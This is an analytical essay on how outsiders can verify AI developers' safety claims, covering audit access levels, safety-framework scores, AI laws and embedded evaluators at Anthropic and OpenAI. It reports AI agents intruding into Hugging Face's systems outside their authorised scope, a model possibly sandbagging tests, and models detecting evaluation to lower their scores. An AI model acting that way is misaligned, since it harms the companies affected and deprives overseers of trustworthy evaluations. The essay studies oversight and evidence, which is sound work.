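The FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978, and the OECD adopted an international version in 1981. Under the FDA's rules, a laboratory must write a protocol before a study, put a named director in charge, and keep the raw data and specimens. Staff who take no part in the study must monitor it, and the laboratory must let government inspectors in. EFSA was referring to standards of this kind when it defended the manufacturers' glyphosate studies. These standards make a study traceable, but a laboratory can follow every rule and still use a test too insensitive to find the harm.

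### What AI has instead

| Safeguard in drug trials | Closest counterpart for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration before the trial | No register of developers' planned safety tests |
| Fixed endpoint | Thresholds in safety frameworks, which developers write and can change |
| Data on each patient | Test transcripts, which developers show to a few evaluators |
| Site inspection | Evaluators whom some companies invite in, and the European Union's power to evaluate models |
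| Penalties for false data | Fines in California and the European Union |

Registration would be the easiest to introduce, since it requires only a dated list and someone to hold it. Inspection is harder because an AI developer has no single equivalent of a patient's medical notes, and the relevant records may be spread across training logs, chat messages and several versions of a model.

Even if AI had all five safeguards, it would still differ from drugs in two ways. A developer can change a model's filters overnight, while a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Drug trials also usually measure something close to what doctors care about, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons measures a substitute, such as answers to laboratory questions. An inspector could confirm the model's score on such a test, but not that a novice using the model would fail to make a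 weapon.

### Four grades of access

How much an outsider can verify depends on what the developer lets them use.

| Access | What the tester can do | Claims the tester can check | Claims still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts to the released product | How the product behaves, and whether a published score is repeatable | What the model could do without its safeguards |
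| Interface without safeguards | Turn off filters, or use a version that does not refuse | How dangerous the model's abilities could be if the safeguards failed | Whether the model is hiding an ability |
| Activations and weights | Examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it | Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability or removes a safeguard | What happened during training or inside the company |
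| Training records and staff | Read logs and incident reports, and interview employees | Whether the company followed its own procedures, and whether the model had seen the test questions | Anything missing from the records and unknown to the staff interviewed |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the values it calculates from them while handling a prompt. Access to both is useful when a model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which OpenAI admitted it would probably miss in Astra. A tester with the weights could retrain the model on a few correct answers and see whether its score on the remaining questions jumps. A large jump would suggest that the model could already have answered more of them correctly. A score that stayed low would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the retraining might have failed.

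Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests miss dangers that arise while a company uses the model internally, and weaknesses in the company's monitoring. As an evaluator, Apollo would gain work if developers accepted this argument, but the intrusion at Hugging Face supports it. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, so testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed the problem.

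### The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues turn these kinds of access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Readers can use the level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves and to see what the auditors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
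|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, abilities that need skilled prompting, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several key systems in more depth, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
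| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models, training data, internal messages about safety, and any relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion, and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

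At AAL-1 the auditors largely believe what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a developer that reported only its favourable results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for situations in which each party assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

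Much of the proposal aims to prevent "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot while employees use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Or the company might connect a model to new tools or relax a filter after the auditor has tested it correctly. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to study the company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to withdraw a conclusion automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

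Auditors also have to find out what a company has not shown them. One method is to account for all the company's computing power, since a large block of unexplained use could be a secret training run. Another method, taken from financial auditing, is that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, although several of them work at METR. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

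Under their plan, the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it was fair. An assessment panel would normally see only what the public sees, but the summary would at least give the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions.

### What companies have promised in writing

An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework needs promises specific enough to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on how they identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the whole process. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each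 of the 780 resulting judgments.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of them on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

Commitments to independent oversight were especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company scored as high as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework does not specify which result would trigger a pause, an outsider could repeat the company's tests and still be unable to tell whether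 the company had kept its commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, a company could let outsiders repeat its tests without having promised to. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, a group that advocates stronger risk management, and several had helped write the standard they applied. The paper includes the quotations and reasoning behind its scores, so readers who disagree with a score can work out their own. Some of the companies have revised their frameworks since then.

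### What the law requires, and who sees the results

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access, including to source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest AI has to a drug regulator's. But the AI Office must protect trade secrets, and it doesn't have to publish a technical review as the FDA does. An outside assessment panel would see only what the Commission or the company chose to release. The EU has its own scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but its job is to help enforce the law.

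California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more information public. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new leading model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. An assessment panel can read these documents but cannot expect to see the summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. Developers may also remove trade secrets and sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe the removals as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, so a court or investigator could later compare the two versions.

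SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This gives assessors some reason to believe a plain factual claim in a system card. It helps less with vague claims, or with tests that the company never mentions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework.

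Lawsuits may reveal more than routine reports. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes to trial, internal records could become public, and any assessor could then cite them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A panel will be able to read the published frameworks and the state's annual reports, though probably not the incident files. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. How much these audits help a panel will depend on how much the auditors can publish, since only a statement that a company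 had passed would add little to the company's own report.

Leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The accord gives an assessment panel no right to the evaluation results, so what the panel sees depends on each company's contract with its evaluators.

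### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic began on 15 October with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could criticise in public.

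Anthropic is developing three grades of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest grade do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that grade and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An assessor should find out an evaluator's grade before relying on its report, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish may have had to leave out its worst findings.

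The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

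Readers can thus see roughly what is missing, which is more than a blacked-out appendix would show them. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to take METR's word for it. When experts might disagree about what the evidence means, a second team needs to see it too. METR's access was close to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, but METR published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and an AAL-2 audit should take months.

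OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
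- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a test that the company dropped after a bad result, but Apollo found no record of it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI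 had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. By contrast, an FDA inspector who heard the same story at a clinic could demand the records.

Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

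An assessment panel will be able to read the reports these evaluators publish, but not the evidence behind many of the findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's stated safety claims. That format would suit a panel well, because the panel could cite the verdict on the particular claim it was assessing.

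### Objections from companies and critics

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that firms already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" can study confidential files while staying out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict. This protects secrets during an audit, but it does not settle what the auditors may publish, since the facts a company most wants to hide may be the ones that reveal the risk. METR's report on Anthropic had this problem. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration, which seems fairer than letting the company decide.

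Some information is too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that gives papers separate badges for making materials public, having reviewers examine them and having the results validated. A company can earn recognition for showing reviewers proprietary material without publishing it. Technology may also help. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side protect its material from the other during an evaluation, though so far only on small models not in commercial use.

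The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Many people who understand leading models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, letting large accountancy firms hire specialist groups, and using recent company employees for narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. For now, a few organisations do much of the auditing. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public learns about both companies, and its two reports would not be fully independent evidence.

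Of the objections to outside evaluators, payment by the companies they assess has the worst history. Industrial Bio-Test depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, and Enron's accountants depended heavily on a few large clients. METR takes no payment from AI companies for assessing risks, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

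Anthropic could reply that somebody has to pay for audits and that non-profits cannot cover every model. Brundage and colleagues accept company payment at the lower assurance levels if the fee does not depend on the result, but at AAL-3 they want other funding. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees raises doubts about the auditor's independence. An AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients would struggle to stay below that limit.

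Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which assigns its own reviewers and charges the same whether it approves or rejects the drug. AI developers could pay into a common fund that chose the auditors. They might still press the fund to be lenient, as critics say drug companies do with the FDA, but no developer could dismiss an auditor for publishing a bad result.

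## Can developer evidence support a high-confidence finding?

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but an assessment panel still cannot read most of what they see. A sceptic could argue that the panel should therefore never express high confidence about the most capable AI systems:

1. High confidence requires robust evidence, including independent lines of evidence.
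2. Developers produce most of the evidence on these systems, or control the access that outsiders need to produce it.
3. Such evidence is neither independent nor verifiable.
4. So no finding that relies on it deserves high confidence.

The conclusion would follow if all three premises held without exception, but each has exceptions, and these matter much more for some findings than for others.

### Does high confidence require robust evidence?

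Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the choice of confidence level partly to judgement, so a team could report high confidence on medium evidence without breaking any rule, though most teams would probably hesitate to do so. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC and found that their confidence rose more with how strong they thought the evidence was than with agreement.

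Agreement among AI specialists is also a poor substitute for evidence. The IPCC uses "agreement" to mean agreement across the scientific community, which is most useful when scientists have reached their views in different ways. If fifty specialists accept a company's test result because it is the only one available, their agreement is not further evidence that the result is correct.

Understanding a mechanism can increase confidence in a finding, as it did for the IPCC's finding that the Atlantic circulation will weaken. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behavior from its training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate their instructions.

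A few findings need neither several studies nor a theory. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, and a direct observation can be that strong. Engineers who can see a collapsed bridge do not need independent studies to establish that it collapsed. The requirement for independent lines of evidence applies mainly to conclusions that scientists infer from many imperfect measurements, such as how quickly AI models are improving.

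### Which findings depend on developers

Much of the evidence about AI does not come from developers. Economists studying its effect on jobs, for example, do not need a company's permission to analyse employment data. The UN panel cites one study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. An assessor can investigate why the results differ. Victims, police and online platforms can document scams and fake sexual images. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's knowledge.

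Developers have the most control over evidence about unreleased models, models running without safeguards, training, and their own use of AI. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. They rate reproducibility as high for ordinary image-recognition tests, moderate for general benchmarks, low for safety scores, minimal for summaries of attempts to misuse a model, and near zero for conclusions about risks to society. These grades are their own judgement, based partly on published transparency scores, but they fit the examples of missing protocols and redacted reports.

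A panel could therefore write much of an AI assessment without relying on developers, but it would struggle to write the chapters on the most dangerous abilities of leading models.

### Admissions, public tests and outside witnesses

Evidence from a single interested party can support a firm finding if someone else can check it, as with drug trials. Some developer evidence about AI is easier to check or believe than sceptics think.

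A claim is more believable when it goes against the developer's interest, but that does not let anyone check it. When OpenAI conceded that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by Astra, readers had a good reason to believe the company but no way to repeat the test. The added credibility also applies only to bad news, so it does not support a developer's claim that its model is safe.

A developer's test result is stronger evidence when outsiders can repeat the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-verified web documents to make it reproducible. A university with the same documents and model version could check Anthropic's score. Few tests of dangerous abilities can be repeated this way, because companies have good reasons to keep the questions private and the public version of a model has safeguards that the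 developer may have switched off for its own tests.

Customers, cloud providers, victims and other outside witnesses could confirm a developer's account from their own records. Hugging Face, for example, had logged the intrusion into its systems before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But witnesses can report only what they could observe. Hugging Face could not have known about attempts to break into another company, or about the test runs in which OpenAI's agents behaved well.

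### What one case can settle

One verified break-in is enough to show that an AI agent can break into a company's systems, even if the developer hid 999 failed attempts. But claims about how often something happens, the most a model can do, or whether a danger is absent all depend on results that the developer may not have reported.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What unreported results could do |
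|---|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | An agent can break into a company's systems | One verified case | Nothing, once someone has verified the case |
| How often it happens | Agents do this in 1 per cent of runs | A full count of runs, or a random sample | Move the true rate up or down |
| How much at most | A model cannot complete attacks of more than ten steps | Thorough attempts to get the best performance from the model | Refute the claim with one success |
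| Something is absent | A model never works against its users | A full record, plus tests that the model cannot recognise | Refute the claim with one failure |

The absence of misbehaviour is hard to establish by testing. If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is p, the probability that it completes n independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for p, which is about 3 ÷ n when n is large. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with misbehaviour in about 0.3 per cent of tasks, or about 3,000 incidents a day if customers gave the model a million similar tasks daily.

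A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when there are fewer trials. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that these helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same calculation, nine successes are compatible with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each launch.

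Missing results can make the limit meaningless. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, sets 100 aside as invalid and publishes the other 900, in which the model never misbehaved. Readers would calculate an upper limit of 0.33 per cent. If the model had misbehaved in all 100 missing tests, it would have misbehaved in 10 per cent of all 1,000.

The calculation also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The UN panel warns that models may detect when they are being tested, and might then lower their performance on tests of dangerous abilities. If so, a clean record is weak evidence about ordinary use, however many tests the developer ran and published.

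A claim about a model's maximum ability has a similar weakness, because a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra were 37 points apart because of the software around the model, and someone may soon write software that raises the score further.

Even a claim that something can happen may involve a comparison. "This model can help attackers" normally means that attackers would achieve more with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. One successful attack would not show this, because the attackers might have succeeded without the model. An assessor would need to compare people who had the model with similar people who did not.

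### Five claims from 2026

The ratings below are the author's own. They use the IPCC's terms, but neither the IPCC nor any of the organisations concerned has endorsed them.

| Claim | Who produced the evidence | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack | A government institute, using models supplied by developers | Medium | High | High |
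| AI agents have acted outside their authorised scope on real systems | A victim, a developer and outside investigators | Robust | High | Very high |
| Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers | The developer, with some support from outside research on other models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research | The developer, using its own models as judges | Limited | Low | No level for the figure; medium that the share rose |
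| Opus 5.5 poses a low misalignment risk | The developer | Limited | Low | No level |

The UK AI Security Institute's result deserves high confidence because it is a claim that something can happen, and the institute observed it happening. The institute sells no models and has little reason to exaggerate. It depends on developers for early access, but a developer would struggle to fake a successful attack on a network the institute built. The evidence is medium rather than robust because one institute designed and scored the test and keeps details of its methods private. If another evaluator got the same result on its own simulated network, the evidence would be robust. A fault in the scoring program, or a sign that the models had seen the solution in training, would lower the rating.

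High confidence in the simulation's results does not justify high confidence about real companies. A real network may have staff who notice an intruder and stop the attack, and an assessor would need to know how closely the simulation reproduced this. Without that information, low confidence would be more appropriate for the claim that the same models could successfully attack a well-defended company.

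The evidence for agents acting outside their authorised scope is the strongest of the five. Hugging Face had not authorised anyone to enter its systems, and its records and OpenAI's separately show that AI agents did. An assessment could reasonably state this as fact. The UN panel had less evidence when it reported on 1 July that signs of agents violating their instructions were accumulating, because the intrusion began eight days later. Only a major discovery, such as proof that people had directed the agents at each step, would now lower the rating.

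A claim about how often agents do this does not warrant the same rating. Companies do not publish the number of comparable runs that ended without incident, and nobody knows how many incidents they failed to detect. An outside investigator would need a random sample of runs, including the uneventful ones, to estimate a rate.

Anthropic made its statement about Mythos 5 in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The statement harms the company, since a model that could help attackers invites regulation, although customers also learn from it that the model is powerful. The UN panel writes that studies show AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This outside research supports the direction of Anthropic's claim but does not establish the word "significantly".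 Medium confidence in the claim as a whole seems fair, with no firm view on how much the model would help.

A controlled trial in which skilled teams attempted harmless but similar work with and without the model could settle more of the question. SecureBio's review of Anthropic's August risk report might also help, if Anthropic approves its publication. The safeguards would need a separate rating, because the statement covers only the model without them.

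In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This claim deserves less confidence than the first because it is a reassuring claim that a capability is absent, and better prompting or one unreported success could overturn it.

The 26 per cent figure comes from a September 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that Claude had led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work. If such a judge misses 10 per cent of the work that Claude leads and wrongly adds 10 per cent of the work that people lead, an observed share of 26 per cent implies a true share of

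(0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.20.

But if the same judge had wrongly added 10 per cent of the work in February, February's share would have been at least 10 per cent, and Anthropic reported less than 1 per cent. A constant error of this size therefore cannot explain the results, though the judge could have become less accurate as Claude took on more work that was hard to classify.

The word "leads" is a larger problem, because two reasonable people could disagree about who led a project if Claude wrote the code and an engineer chose the question. When a quantity's direction is clear but its size is poorly known, Mastrandrea and colleagues' rule is to rate confidence in the direction where possible, which suits this claim. Anthropic could strengthen the figure by having people classify a random sample of the work without seeing the models' answers, and by letting METR publish the comparison.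 If another developer adopted the same definition, readers could also see whether 26 per cent was unusual.

Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of misalignment has the weakest support. Misalignment here means that the model would pursue goals its developers did not intend. The judgement is a claim about absence, made by the company that sells the model, and "low" also depends on how much risk is considered acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a company's statement that its model poses low risk as an example of a conclusion outsiders can rarely check, because companies describe their methods vaguely and rely on internal testers.

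Agreement is also low, because experts disagree widely about whether people will lose control of advanced AI. Under the IPCC's rule, a finding with limited evidence and low agreement gets no confidence level. The lack of a confidence level does not mean that Opus 5.5 is dangerous. Anthropic may be right, but an assessment panel cannot give readers enough reason to believe it.

METR's staff at Anthropic could change this rating if they examined the claim and published a verdict along with a random sample of the model's work in ordinary use. Defining "low" clearly, for example as fewer than one serious incident in a stated number of tasks, would also give them something to test. A single verified case of the model deliberately sabotaging its users' work would count heavily against Anthropic's judgement.

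### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Policymakers who see so few high-confidence ratings may decide to wait for better evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, arguing that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Several of the state's members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of AI models causing mass casualties.

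Casper and colleagues warn that setting too high a bar for evidence favours the industry that produces much of it. If a government acts only on robust evidence of danger, a developer can gain by not testing for a dangerous ability or not publishing a bad result. When Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues add that researchers gather evidence unevenly, and tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, have never happened before, or mostly affect people unlike themselves.

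Recent arguments about AI have been compared with older ones about tobacco and climate change. In a 1965 debate on tobacco, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Similar arguments helped industries delay rules on acid rain and the ozone layer.

This history shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand wants to delay. Casper and colleagues also discuss only cases in which the danger was real, with no false alarms for comparison, so a policymaker cannot learn from these examples how often early action turns out to be right.

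Their best argument is independent of the history. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting duty, because the reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

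Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind, such as having developers register their leading models with a government, report serious incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. According to their February 2025 table, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and the United States one. No country they examined let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. California and New York have since passed laws that require some of the missing reports.

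Companies object that so many duties would burden them. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. That answers the objection for OpenAI and Anthropic, but a small developer could struggle to pay for an outside assessment. A rule could exempt companies below a certain size or let them pay into a shared fund.

Companies also fear that honest reports would lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. They point out that voluntary disclosure can leave dangers unrecorded, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put them in writing. A legal duty to keep records would make it harder for a company to protect itself by staying ignorant.

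Casper and colleagues criticized *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for a high standard of evidence for the risks behind "highly committal policy". They found its recommendations too vague and objected that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to companies that future regulation might affect. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to read an article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

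In 2025 the same researchers and three others published more detailed proposals, along with a list of outside interests. They argued that governments should use policy to generate evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith. They also proposed that developers and outside testers explain who paid for each test and whether the tester could disclose unfavourable results.

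Most of these ideas overlap with the 15 goals, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would let governments demand information now. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or sell. Agreeing in advance how to respond to a particular finding, as the 2025 proposals recommend, is a useful way to narrow this disagreement, because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

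### Acting on medium confidence

The UN panel, like the International AI Safety Report, calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma", but does not consider it insurmountable. The responses it describes include tracking how systems behave after release and expanding databases of incidents, as other high-risk industries have done.

A government can also act before the evidence is strong. Suppose that a danger would cause damage L if it were real, that a measure costing C would prevent all of that damage, and that p is the probability that the danger is real. The measure is worth its cost if

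p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If the damage would be $10 billion, a reporting duty that cost $50 million and prevented it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5 per cent. A ban that cost $2.5 billion would need a probability above 25 per cent. If experts' estimates ranged from 2 to 15 per cent, the reporting duty would be worthwhile on every estimate and the ban on none, so the government could choose the reporting duty before the experts settled their disagreement.

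Real measures rarely prevent all the damage, so the danger must be more probable to justify them. A more serious weakness of the calculation is that if L is large enough, even an invented danger with a tiny probability would justify almost any expense. In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

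Medium confidence is a reasonable minimum for burdensome measures. It excludes dangers supported only by a plausible story, but a developer cannot block action by withholding the best evidence. This minimum may be too high for measures that impose little burden and mainly produce information.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing a real danger. For example, "There is no robust evidence that this model helps novices build weapons" and "tests could not rule out that this model helps novices build weapons" may describe the same results. A policymaker who read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so an assessment panel should print both. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, because decision-makers need this information to manage risk.

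Early action can still waste money or keep useful products from people who need them. The UN panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and concluded that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A government that acts on medium confidence should therefore set an expiry date for the measure and collect the data that would justify renewing it.

For Mythos 5, medium confidence would be enough for a government to require Anthropic to keep the model's safeguards in place and let an outside body test them. Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5 has no confidence level, so a government should not relax a rule or ban the model because of it, but could reasonably ask to see the evidence.
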